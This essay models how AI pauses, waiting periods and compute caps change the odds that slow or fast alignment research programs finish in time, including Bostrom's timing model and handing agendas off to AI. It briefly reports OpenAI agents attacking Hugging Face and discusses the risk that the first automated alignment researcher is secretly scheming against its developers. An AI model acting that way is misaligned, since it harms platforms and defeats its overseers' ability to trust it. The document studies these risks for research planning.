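Many recent proposals would slow AI progress without stopping it. Leicht (2026) argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that it would be a blunder to halt progress and then resume it in a worse position, and that choosing a speed institutions can handle is more promising.

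If capabilities research continues at a fraction c of its normal speed for D years, the multiplier for a program that is still unfinished at the end becomes

e^(h(q − c)D).

Halving the speed of capabilities research for four years gives the slow program the same 20 percent chance as pausing it for two. The fast program has a 78 percent chance with the slowdown, compared with 90 percent with the pause, because it finishes before the slowdown ends and so gets only part of the delay. If a policy slows alignment and capabilities research equally, q equals c and the slow program gains nothing. If it slows alignment research more, the program's chance falls.

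Capabilities research may also catch up after a pause. Chips and algorithms can keep improving while developers train no new models, which leaves an *overhang*, a stock of unused improvements that developers can apply all at once. If they immediately recover half of the progress lost in a two-year pause, the slow program's chance of finishing in time is 16.5 percent instead of 20. If they recover all of it, the pause gains the program nothing unless it finishes before the restart. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes letting developers keep training but making them wait before using a new model for anything except safety tests, partly to avoid an overhang.

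Some developers might ignore the rules. If 30 percent of normal progress continues in secret, a two-year pause gives the slow program an 18 percent chance of finishing in time. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) points out that a company could evade almost any limit on AI research by using unmonitored computers. He wants companies to disclose how they use their computing power, and auditors to check. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that their basic auditing method couldn't verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent.

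### What rivals do

The first developer to build transformative AI sets the deadline, so a pause by one company or country delays it only until others catch up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) estimates that the United States could pause alone for about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint pause by the two countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years. In the running example, a six-month delay raises the slow program's chance of finishing in time to 15 percent and the fast program's to 67 percent.

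A slowdown in one country might also slow its rivals. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) note in *How to pace the US frontier* that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to imitate and less advanced algorithms to steal.

Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the main American advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI computing power, and that the lead of a few months matters less. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast. If American labs slowed to the Chinese speed for four years, c would be about 0.53 and the slow program's chance would rise to about 20 percent.

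Parrack also suggests that a steadier pace may slow the United States little or not at all, because it would avoid failed training runs and forced pauses like those that recently delayed OpenAI by weeks or months. That would help the country's competitive position, but if AI progresses just as fast, alignment programs gain no time.

### Anthropic's measures in 2026

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. He proposed "pacing", or slowing the growth of capabilities without halting training, so that safety work can keep up. Each company would admit outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on limits, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states.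 He believed an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time for alignment.

At the end of November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would include a speed limit on AI building its own successors. He still considered a full pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believed companies can build it safely.

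Anthropic also took three steps of its own:

- It delayed *pretraining* its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay.
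- It agreed to try a 14-day waiting period before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first.
- It moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

Delaying a model can delay the deadline by much less. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimates that the six-week delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days because other research continues, though he thinks his group's forecasting model slightly underestimates the effect. A waiting period can delay the deadline by more than its own length, because its effects build up over several generations of models. If companies kept to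 a 14-day wait throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, Lifland expects that full automation of that research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate delays to a later milestone, superintelligence. A 14-day wait delays it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delays are short because researchers can keep using the best AI model that has finished its wait, which is only slightly behind the newest one.

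A larger measure would limit how much computing power companies use to improve capabilities. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) roughly estimates that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay the rapid takeoff of AI-driven research by a year. The table shows the running example with these delays added and both programs at full speed.

| Measure | Delay in the deadline | Slow program's chance | Fast program's chance |
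|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 13.5% | 61% |
| Six-week delay of pretraining | 2 to 3 days | About 13.5% | 61% |
| 14-day waiting period | 2 to 4 weeks | 13.6–13.7% | 61–62% |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | 2 to 5 months | 14–15% | 63–66% |
| 15 percent cap on computing power for capabilities | About 1 year | 16.5% | 74% |
| The extra time Amodei hopes for | 1 to 2 years | 16.5–20% | 74–90% |

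The staff transfers also add people to safety work, as well as taking them from capabilities. If such transfers made the slow program 10 percent faster, its chance of finishing in time would rise to 16 percent, almost as much as a one-year delay would raise it. But the program would gain only if some of the staff joined it, and security and monitoring are different work from developing a new theory.

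### Proposals for a much longer slowdown

Lifland replied to Amodei that making the risk very small would take "many years of slowdown". Lifland doesn't think researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

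This disagreement is largely about which program people need. If a program like the fast one is enough, an extra two years raises its chance of finishing in time to 90 percent, and Amodei's plan looks reasonable. If people need the slow program, the same two years still leave it with only a 20 percent chance of finishing in time.

The AI Futures Project would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. The pause is meant to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. The agreement could be Plan A, from the project's own scenario *AI 2040*, which would control the pace of AI internationally as part of a wider set of policies, or Plan S, the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose. If negotiations fail and China seems determined to race, Plan B is to resume development as slowly as the United States can without losing,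 while trying to slow China.

Lifland and colleagues describe a temporary pause and three longer-term options for a domestic slowdown. The first would require companies to use, for example, at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research whose code and results they publish. The second would require them to use only models at least nine months old for AI research. The third would require them to keep the chance of existential catastrophe, as judged by outside assessors, below a limit such as 1 percent per month.

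Scher and colleagues propose stopping progress for much longer, possibly for decades. Under their treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and monitors those between 10^22 and 10^24. Inspectors would track AI chips and check how their owners use them.

The treaty also restricts research, because better algorithms would otherwise undermine the limits on training. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years at that rate, a permitted training run could match one that takes 81 times as much computing power today. Eventually even home computers would be dangerous. The restrictions would be as narrow as possible but might still cover a good deal of AI research, so they could lower q for alignment programs that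 need new models or new training methods. Most theoretical work on agency could probably continue.

Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. In the running example, five years at full speed would let the fast program finish and give the slow program a 37 percent chance of finishing. A ten-year pause would let both finish. The treaty's restrictions would end only under conditions such as a years-long record of success in alignment research and an established consensus that the methods work. In practice, this means waiting for R instead of choosing D in advance.

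The chance that a program finishes in time doesn't reflect the downsides of waiting. By that measure alone, a permanent ban would be best, because every program that can succeed would eventually do so.

### Bostrom's model of how long to wait

The philosopher Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, weighs one of those costs, the deaths that a successful superintelligence might prevent. In the basic model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. If the launch succeeds, better medicine extends this to 1,400 years, and if it fails, everyone dies. Safety research reduces the risk of failure by the same fraction each year, so a launch after t years fails with probability

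P(t) = p₀e^(−rt),

where p₀ is the risk today and r is the rate of safety progress. The best launch date is the one that gives people the longest average remaining life.

Waiting a little longer reduces the risk at a rate of rP, but people keep dying at a rate of m₀, or 1/40 a year. Those deaths are a loss only if the launch would have succeeded, which has probability 1 − P. People also get to live through the wait, which is worth 1/1,400 of a successful launch per year. That fraction equals m₁, the death rate after success. The gain and the loss balance when rP = m₀(1 − P) − m₁, so people should launch once the risk has fallen to

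P = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

The table gives this level of risk for several rates of safety progress, along with waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk is now 20% | Wait if risk is now 50% | Wait if risk is now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
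| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Both very fast and very slow safety progress favor short waits. When progress is fast, it is worth waiting until the risk is very low, but that doesn't take long. When progress is very slow, the drop in risk from another year of waiting doesn't make up for the deaths the delay causes, so people should launch unless the risk is extremely high. The longest waits come in between, when research is slow but still reduces the risk enough each year to justify the delay.

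Risk doesn't decline smoothly under a program that is useless until it is complete. If the slow program were certain to remove all the risk after ten years and did nothing before then, waiting for it would lengthen the average life whenever the present risk is above about 22 percent. For the fast program, the threshold is about 6 percent. A slow program can therefore justify a long wait even if it doesn't reduce the risk for most of that time, provided people have good reason to expect it to succeed.

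These verdicts consider only the interests of people alive today. Bostrom calls this the *person-affecting* perspective. It leaves out future generations, whose existence would depend on avoiding extinction, and including them can make a very large difference. Suppose the only drawback of waiting were a 0.1 percent chance per year of extinction from some other cause. If the risk from AI started at 50 percent and fell by 10 percent a year, the same formula would give a wait of about 38 years instead of 9.4, until the risk was below 1 percent.

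### Is a late pause worth more?

Bostrom also considers how the rate of safety progress might change over time. Before AGI exists, researchers make moderate progress because they can study only weaker systems. Once it exists, they can examine the actual system, test it in confinement and use its abilities for safety research. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" in the first weeks or months, then about a year of fast progress, then several years at roughly the pre-AGI rate, and finally very slow progress.

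In this multiphase model, time spent just after AGI becomes available reduces the risk most. The best plan is often to pause at that point for a few months or years, and sometimes to get there faster than developers otherwise would. Bostrom adds imperfect safety tests, which let people launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing.

The windfall comes from having the finished system to examine and a capable AI to help with the research. Examining the system would do little for a theory that doesn't need advanced models, such as a proof about agents in general, but having AI work on the proof might help a great deal. Suppose a one-year pause begins just before the deadline would otherwise arrive, and AI makes the slow program three times as fast during that year. The program's chance of finishing in time rises to 25 percent, compared with 16.5 percent for a one-year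 pause today at normal speed. If AI can't help with the theory, the late pause also gives 16.5 percent.

A late pause might never happen, because people might not recognize the right moment or might not agree to stop. In this example, a late pause is better than a pause today that is certain to happen only if the late pause has more than about a 27 percent chance of happening. Without AI's help, a late pause is better only if it is more likely to happen than a pause today.

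Scher and colleagues give several reasons not to wait before pausing. Nobody can reliably predict when AI will become dangerous. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, inspectors have to control every use of it as well as further training. More chips and secret facilities would make a later agreement harder to enforce. Bostrom warns that pausing too early is risky too, since people may decide the pause was pointless and refuse another when it would help more. A pause could also become permanent, move AI work into the military or lead to a more totalitarian state.

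Bostrom regards a pause by the leading company as relatively attractive, because it needs no new enforcement and ends when a rival catches up. For a slow research program, this time limit is the main weakness. A lead of a few months may be enough time to test a finished system, but it is far too little to finish a theory that needs years more work.

### Forecasts that already include a pause

A *conditional* forecast assumes that something will or won't happen. The AI Futures Project's November forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so anyone using it has to add the possibility of a pause. An *unconditional* forecast gives the chance that AI arrives by each date without such an assumption. A typical Metaculus question asks only when the event will occur, so its forecasters should already have allowed for pauses, and adding one would count it twice.

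Suppose a forecaster starts with the running hazard, allows for a 30 percent chance of a two-year pause, and gets an unconditional probability of 15.5 percent that transformative AI is more than ten years away. Someone who doesn't know how the forecaster got this number might add the same chance of a pause again and get 18 percent. If governments then announced a two-year pause, multiplying 15.5 percent by the full e^0.4 would give 23 percent. The correct answer is 20 percent, because the original estimate already included a 30 percent chance of the pause.

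An unconditional forecast may account for a pause's effect on the deadline, but it can't account for the effect on a particular program. It is safer to start with a forecast that assumes no pause, calculate the program's chance of finishing with and without one, and average the two, weighted by the probability of a pause. If the slow program would run at half speed during a pause, its chance is 16.5 percent with a pause and 13.5 percent without one. The weighted average is 14.4 percent, whereas reading the unconditional forecast at ten years gives 15.5 percent.

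When a forecast doesn't state its assumptions about pauses, the forecaster may be able to say how likely they assumed a pause was and how long they expected it to last. If nobody can find out, the estimate should include no extra pause, with a note that the forecast may already contain one.

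## Deciding what unfinished research is worth

Suppose transformative AI arrives when the slow program has done seven of its ten years of work. Earlier calculations count this as a total loss. That is right for some programs, but others will have produced results by then that developers can use. AI researchers might also be able to do the last three years of work.

A *payoff function*, V(x), gives the value of a program that has done a share x of its work when the deadline arrives. We measure this value as a fraction of the finished program's value, so V(0) is 0 and V(1) is 1.

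### Four payoff functions

The simplest alternative to an all-or-nothing payoff is one proportional to the work done. The slow program can be treated as ten one-year projects, each worth a tenth of the total. Under the running hazard of 0.2 a year, the first project has an 82 percent chance of finishing before the deadline, the second 67 percent and the tenth 13.5 percent. The expected payoff is the average of the ten chances, or 39 percent of the total. If a half-finished project is worth half as much as a finished one, the expected payoff rises to 43 percent.

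For any smooth payoff function and a program that needs W years of work, the next small piece of work adds V′(x) dx to the value. That piece counts only if the deadline comes after year Wx, so

expected value = ∫₀¹ V′(x) S(Wx) dx.

If the payoff is proportional to progress, V′(x) is always 1, and with a constant hazard h the expected payoff is (1 − e^(−hW))/(hW) of the payoff from finishing. For the slow program, hW is 2, so this is (1 − 0.135)/2, or 43 percent.

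| Payoff function | Value of half the work | Slow program | Fast program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing until complete | 0% | 13.5% | 61% |
| Late results worth most (x²) | 25% | 30% | 72% |
| Proportional (x) | 50% | 43% | 79% |
| Early results worth most (2x − x²) | 75% | 57% | 85% |

If the two programs would be equally valuable when complete, the fast one is worth 4.5 times as much as the slow one under the all-or-nothing payoff, but only 1.8 times as much under the proportional payoff.

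The payoff function also changes which part of the deadline forecast matters. With a proportional payoff and the median held at 3.5 years, the slow program is worth 37 percent of its full value under a rising hazard, 43 percent under a constant one and 47 percent under a falling one. With an all-or-nothing payoff, the range is much wider, from 0.3 to 26 percent. The tail of the forecast matters much less under a proportional payoff because most of the value comes from work done in the first few years.

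Near-term forecasts matter more when the payoff is proportional. The earlier mixture gave AI trends a 70 percent chance of continuing, and doubling the hazard in the case where they continue lowered the slow program's chance of finishing by less than one percentage point. Here, the same change lowers the program's value by 7 points, from 40 to 33 percent.

### Programs of each kind

Research on formal guarantees is close to all-or-nothing. A proof that a system stays within its limits guarantees nothing if one step is missing, because the system might fail at that step. Bates's race model treats all of alignment this way, as a single discovery.

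In interpretability, the later results may be worth the most. *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs* notes that researchers could get interesting-looking results by explaining 40 to 60 percent of a behavior, while the part that matters was plausibly in the 99 percent range or deeper. Suppose that explaining 60 percent of a network is worth 1 percent as much as explaining all of it, and that the share explained equals the share of work done. The value then grows with about the ninth power of that share, and the slow program is worth 17 percent, not much more than under all-or-nothing.

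The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, has a program that would be useful in a similar way. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a way to estimate a simple neural network's average output from its weights, without running it on sample inputs. ARC hopes that such methods will eventually reveal whether an AI would undermine human control in unusual situations that tests might miss. The method beats random sampling on wide networks with random weights, but ARC thinks it must also work on trained networks to be of practical use. ARC published the underlying algorithm in 2022, and four years of progress since then have produced little that a developer could use.

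When a program solves many separate problems, its payoff is closer to proportional to the share it finishes. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents reduced ten kinds of bad behavior. A model that has stopped deceiving people is safer even if it still flatters them, so fixing five of ten equally serious problems might be worth about half as much as fixing all ten. The problems aren't completely separate, though, because fixing one can make another worse. So when Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, it had to address all ten together, and Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly worsened one of them.

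In the same test, Sonnet needed only about 2,400 training examples to come close to the released model's score. Published training pipelines for open models have used between 300,000 and 1.4 million human or AI preference comparisons. If a few thousand examples achieve most of what alignment training can, stopping the work early loses little. But the score covers only ten known problems. If the main danger is a rare failure that nobody has a test for, most of the value still comes from the later work.

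### Telling which payoff applies

To value an unfinished program, we can ask whether a developer could use anything it has produced if it stopped tomorrow. If nothing will be usable until the program finishes, the payoff is all-or-nothing. Otherwise, we can list the usable results, estimate when each will be ready, and multiply its value by the chance that transformative AI arrives after that date.

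Suppose the slow program will produce a test for one kind of deception after 3 years, worth 10 percent of the total, and a method that works on narrow systems after 6 years, worth another 20 percent. The remaining 70 percent comes only at the end. The expected value is

0.1 × S(3) + 0.2 × S(6) + 0.7 × S(10) = 21%.

In this calculation, doubt about ultimate success should reduce only the last term, because the first two results don't depend on completing the last stage. If the program has only a 40 percent chance of ever completing that stage, multiplying the last term by 40 percent gives a total of 15 percent. Multiplying every term by 40 percent would give 8 percent.

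Someone outside the program should estimate the values too. According to *Desiderata*, many researchers who moved into interpretability misjudged how useful their work was, partly because it was so easy in that field to seem to be making progress. Criticism from other researchers helped correct this.

### Results that come too late

We defined the deadline as the event after which a result can no longer help. In practice, people often use the date of a milestone such as AGI instead, and some results will still be useful after that. In the comments under *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, David Manheim argued that superintelligence could be a long way off even if an early form of AGI comes soon, and that aligning AGI wouldn't necessarily remove the risks from superintelligence. If he is right, a theory of how to align superintelligence could arrive years after AGI and still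 help.

If a program has no value until it is complete, and then loses half its value for every year it is late, the slow program is worth 19 percent of its on-time value and the fast program 78 percent. They would be worth 13.5 and 61 percent if late results had no value. The fast program gains more because it is never more than 2.5 years late. If late results instead kept 10 percent of their value forever, the slow program would be worth 22 percent and the fast one 65. The slow program does better under this rule because it often finishes many years after the milestone, when halving each year would leave its results with little value.

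Forecasters can also account for useful late results by moving the deadline later, but adding the value of those results separately would then count it twice.

### Nesov's argument for unfinished agendas

In a *handoff*, people pass an unfinished research program to AI systems to continue. Vladimir Nesov argued for this in April 2025, in the post that Manheim was answering. When AI-assisted or fully automated alignment research becomes possible, somebody will have to decide what the AI should work on. People can assign it a line of research only if that line is developed enough to describe, and they can direct the work better if they already understand the subject. Without existing research agendas, they would have to rely more on the AI's judgment about what to study.

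Nesov concluded that a "hopelessly incomplete" agenda could be worth working on now, even if long timelines are unlikely. He had agent foundations and decision theory in mind. Interpretability and methods for controlling AI have more plausible short-term uses, so the case for working on them depends less on this argument.

One reader compared the situation with research on aging. Even if AI eventually solves aging, it will need data on processes that take decades, and people can start collecting those data now. The comparison holds only for work that takes a long time no matter how fast the researchers are. Little work in agent foundations is like that, so the case for starting it early rests mainly on giving direction to later research.

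### Whether anyone would run the agenda

Nikola Jurkovic replied that an agenda is useful to AI researchers only if somebody has them pursue it. He expected that choice to be made by the leaders of AI companies, or by the AI agents those leaders defer to. If the leaders don't respect an agenda, the work on it will probably have been wasted. People who hope to hand off their research should therefore try to build credibility and a widely accepted account of how it would help. They should also put off engineering-heavy projects until AI makes engineering much easier.

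John Wentworth, who posts as johnswentworth, thought this was the right question but disagreed about who would decide. He argued that no company had kept a large lead for long, and that the public could buy access to models nearly as good as the best. Researchers outside the companies could use these models to pursue their own research agendas, so he thought the important thing was to learn how to use AI researchers well.

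Lucas Teixeira objected that the companies have a large advantage in computing power and may keep most of it for their own projects once AI can automate research. Outside researchers might still get faster, but that doesn't help if capabilities research speeds up more. Wentworth answered that only one of the large companies has to keep selling access, and he doubted that computing power would limit alignment research. He is more likely to be right about computing power for research on a mathematical theory than for work that requires training models.

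Thane Ruthenis gave reasons why all the companies might stop selling access at about the same time. A model might become too useful for cyberattacks, or using it in-house might become more profitable than selling it. If progress accelerated, a model 90 days behind the best could be as far behind as GPT-2 was behind GPT-4. The autumn's results somewhat support this, since an internal Anthropic model refuted the two assumptions about computing speed.

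*Desiderata* sides with Jurkovic in expecting the companies to direct most of the AI labor when the first automated alignment researchers appear. Its extreme example is infra-Bayesianism, a highly technical theory of how an agent should learn when none of its models of the world is complete. Even if this were the best path to alignment, companies would be very unlikely to devote their whole automated alignment effort to it. The theory's supporters might do better to look for a related approach that companies find easier to understand.

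According to the post, work is also better to hand off if many agents can do it in parallel and people can divide it into short tasks. Agent foundations is hard to do in parallel because much of it depends on a few central problems that nobody knows how to divide. So agent foundations, the research Nesov most wanted to hand off, may be among the hardest to hand off.

### Wrong directions and untrustworthy researchers

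Charbel-Raphaël Segerie guessed that short timelines make long-term research about 10 times less useful. Half a paper on decision theory is probably better than nothing for a future AI researcher, but if AI is months or a few years away, writing it takes time away from work on policy or the safety of existing systems. He also suspected that theorists liked the argument that unfinished research would help future AI researchers because it justified what they were already doing.

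He also worried that an agenda could do harm. If current work on agent foundations rests on a mistake, giving it to AI researchers might entrench the mistake. He suggested that AI might benefit more from a smaller amount of better guidance, perhaps about methods and how to check results.

Other readers doubted that the AI could be trusted with the research. One wrote that everything depends on whether people can trust it. Another thought Nesov had assumed that an AI able to do this research would have few goals of its own, and a third replied that current models do have few. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people align the next. The plan requires that the first agent isn't already *scheming*, or secretly working against its developers. A research agenda can help with this problem only if it is finished before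 that first agent exists.

One commenter concluded from these doubts that, if AI help is coming soon, the most valuable things to prepare are a way to verify an approach and evidence about whether it can work. Both would still be useful if the AI were only partly trustworthy.

### Agendas that AI continued in 2026

In 2026, Wen and colleagues had agents continue human research on supervising strong models with weak ones, and tested whether giving the agents direction helped. They gave each of nine agents a different, loosely worded research direction and let another nine choose their own. The directed team improved faster and finished with a higher score, because the other agents soon converged on a few approaches. Agents did much worse when they worked from specific ideas that Claude had generated in advance, many of which sounded principled but failed in practice.

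In Chen and colleagues' experiment, agents did no better in 30 runs that started from a human researcher's idea than in 30 that didn't. In all 60 runs, the agents began by reading the same survey of published work, so the result doesn't show that they could do without human research. In a test on flattery, the agents closed 29 percent of the gap to a perfect score with the survey and 21 percent without it. Chen and colleagues ran each version only once, so this is weak evidence that the survey helped.

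The agents also stayed close to what they had read. In the work on flattery, 98 percent of their methods built on an approach people had published in 2023. This supports Nesov's argument, because it suggests that AI follows earlier human work even without explicit instructions. It also makes Segerie's worry more serious, since AI could follow a field that had gone wrong in the same way.

AI agents may need more direction than an open question provides. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on two unpublished research questions, giving them six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that the agents failed partly because they were bad at backtracking and unimaginative when the research design turned out to have flaws. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a study of agents that create benchmarks, likewise found that people still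 played a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with ideas.

ARC has come closest to a deliberate handoff. In June 2026, it opened one of the core problems in its theory agenda to the public through a contest with at least $100,000 in prizes. Entrants had to estimate the average output of random networks as accurately as possible with limited computing power, and ARC encouraged them to use language models. ARC said its research had developed enough that people might make progress on core problems by improving a well-defined score. This is the kind of partial progress Nesov had in mind, because years of human work had turned a vague aim into a problem that AI could attempt.

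ARC strongly expected the best possible methods to avoid sampling. But *A technique census of Phase 1*, an entrant's August survey of the first round, found that sampling methods led among the published solutions. On the contest's deep networks, a simple version of ARC's approach had about 40 times the error of plain sampling. The very best entrants hadn't published their methods, so ARC may still be right. *Phase 1 Report, Submission 327801*, by another entrant, suggested that the scoring discouraged the approaches ARC most wanted.

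ARC had partly prepared for this in its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), which offer separate prizes for the methods that most improve understanding. Entrants may submit AI-written code if people can decipher it, and they must label any AI-written explanation they haven't checked. Giving other people a score to improve is easier than conveying why a high score matters, and people who understood the agenda still had to judge the results.

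There is less evidence for agent foundations itself. In a March 2026 reply to *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a theorist wrote that language models were good at finding known facts but almost always useless for anything new. Asked about later models, the theorist said they were better at what earlier ones could already do, but that it was still unclear whether they could help with new theory. The March reply came before the autumn's mathematical proofs.

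Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell expect to hand some work to AI if timelines are short, according to the 2025 update to *The Plan*, their agenda for understanding how minds form abstractions. They think human understanding will still be the main limit, because people have to be able to tell real progress from plausible nonsense. So they intend to keep working on the foundations until very late.

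### Adding handoff to the payoff

Handoff needs its own term only if the deadline, T, is the arrival of AI that replaces human researchers, and alignment work can still help for some time after that. If T is an AI takeover, any help from AI has to come before T, so it belongs in the speed-up factor. Including the same AI work in both the handoff term and the speed-up factor would count it twice.

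Suppose a program is worth nothing by itself until it is complete, but that a handoff preserves a fraction η of the proportional value of unfinished work. Then V(x) is ηx for an unfinished program and 1 for a finished one. With a constant hazard,

expected value = S(W) + η × [(1 − e^(−hW))/(hW) − S(W)].

The part in square brackets is 30 percentage points for the slow program and 18 for the fast one.

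| Handoff fraction (η) | Slow program | Fast program |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5% | 61% |
| 0.1 | 16.5% | 62% |
| 0.3 | 22% | 66% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 70% |
| 1 | 43% | 79% |

Segerie's guess is less pessimistic than it sounds. If AI arrives after three years, the slow program will have done 30 percent of its work, so η has to be one third for the program to keep a tenth of its full value.

The debate suggests estimating η as a product of probabilities. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that someone runs the agenda with enough computing power, a 50 percent chance that the AI does the work honestly and well, and a 60 percent chance that it finishes while the result can still help. Suppose also that in a third of the cases where all this happens, AI would have succeeded without the human head start. Only the other two thirds count, so η is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.67, or 0.1. If there is also a 30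 percent chance that the agenda is wrong and would do as much harm as a sound one would do good, η falls to 0.04.

We can also check Nesov's claim that the argument doesn't need long timelines. If current trends are certain to continue, the hazard is 0.5 a year and the median is 17 months. Without a handoff, the slow program is then worth 0.7 percent and the fast one 29 percent, a ratio of more than 40. With an η of 0.3 for both, they are worth 6 and 37 percent, a ratio of about 6. Handoff greatly increases the slow program's value, but Segerie's point about what we lose by neglecting faster work still holds unless the slow program's success would be several times as valuable as the fast one's.

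The slow program gains so little in absolute terms because people have done only about a fifth of the work, on average, by the time AI takes over the research. If the first steps give AI most of the direction it needs, the handoff value of completing a fraction x of the work might be 2x − x² instead of x, and the slow program would be worth 10 percent. In that case, a theorist who expects AI to take over research within two years should spend that time stating the main problems precisely and working out how to recognize a solution, and leave most of the proofs to AI.

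## Running the full comparison and checking it for errors

A funder choosing between the slow program and the fast one can calculate the *break-even multiplier*, which is how many times more valuable the slow program's success must be to make up for its worse odds. If the two programs cost the same and are equally likely to succeed eventually, the multiplier equals the fast program's chance of finishing in time divided by the slow program's. When unfinished work has value too, we divide the expected values instead. In *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's guide to judging spending proposals, HM Treasury calls a figure at which the decision changes a *switching value* and asks officials to calculate such figures for any option they prefer.

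### The break-even multiplier under different assumptions

The first row of this table is the original running example. Each later row changes only what its second column states.

| Case | Assumptions | Slow program | Fast program | Break-even multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | Known hazard of 0.2; exactly 10 and 2.5 years of work; no value until complete | 13.5% | 61% | 4.5 |
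| Uncertain hazard, same mean | Hazard follows an exponential distribution averaging 0.2, so the median deadline is 5 years | 33% | 67% | 2.0 |
| Uncertain hazard, same median | Falling hazard; median deadline stays at 3.5 years | 26% | 58% | 2.3 |
| Rising hazard | Hazard grows in proportion to time; median deadline stays at 3.5 years | 0.3% | 70% | About 220 |
| Proportional payoff | Half the work is worth half as much as all of it | 43% | 79% | 1.8 |
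| Lognormal dates, no correlation | Medians of 3.5, 10 and 2.5 years; σ of 1 for the deadline and 0.5 for the programs | 17% | 62% | 3.6 |
| Lognormal dates, correlation of 0.6 | As in the row above, but early deadlines tend to come with early completion | 10% | 66% | 6.9 |
| Equal AI speed-up | AI speeds up alignment and capabilities research by the same factor | 13.5% | 61% | 4.5 |
| Relative AI speed-up of 2 | AI speeds up alignment research twice as much as capabilities research | 37% | 78% | 2.1 |
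| Two-year pause | Certain, starts now; alignment research continues at full speed | 20% | 90% | 4.5 |
| Five-year pause | As in the row above, but longer | 37% | 100% | 2.7 |

With a known hazard h, the multiplier is e^(h × 7.5), because the programs differ by 7.5 years. A two-year pause cuts two years from the time each program must work while the deadline could arrive, so the difference and the multiplier stay the same. The pause greatly improves both programs' chances but gives a funder no reason to switch between them. A pause lowers the multiplier only if it lasts longer than the 2.5 years the fast program needs, because the fast program is then certain to succeed and any extra time helps only the slow one.

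### A funder's central case

In practice, several of these assumptions apply together. Suppose a funder sets the deadline at the arrival of AI that replaces human researchers, and counts the time to adoption in the 10 and 2.5 years. The funder then makes four choices in order:

| Choice | Slow program | Fast program | Break-even multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the earlier mixture: trends continue (70%, hazard 0.5) or break (30%, hazard 0.03) | 23% | 48% | 2.1 |
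| Alignment research goes 1.5 times as fast if trends continue | 25% | 58% | 2.4 |
| If trends continue, there is a 30% chance of a two-year pause starting now | 26% | 70% | 2.7 |
| A handoff preserves a tenth of the proportional value of unfinished work | 29% | 71% | 2.5 |

The mixture already accounts for AI speeding up capabilities research, so the second step adds only AI's help with alignment research. That step also makes the program's finish date and transformative AI's arrival date positively correlated, because alignment research speeds up in the same futures where AI arrives early. Adding a separate correlation for the same cause would count its effect twice.

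AI help and the pause improve both programs' chances but raise the multiplier, because they occur only if trends continue, and then the slow program usually finishes too late anyway. In this central case, the slow program is the better choice if its success would be worth more than 2.5 times as much as the fast program's. Ord's guess that slow options stay best about half the time therefore implies that they clear a threshold like this one about half the time.

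### Which inputs matter most

A *one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis* sets one input to a low value and then a high value while holding the rest at their central values. This table ranks the inputs by the ratio of the largest multiplier to the smallest, counting the central multiplier of 2.5 among the values compared for each input.

| Input | Low and high values | Multiplier at low value | Multiplier at high value |
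|---|---|---|---|
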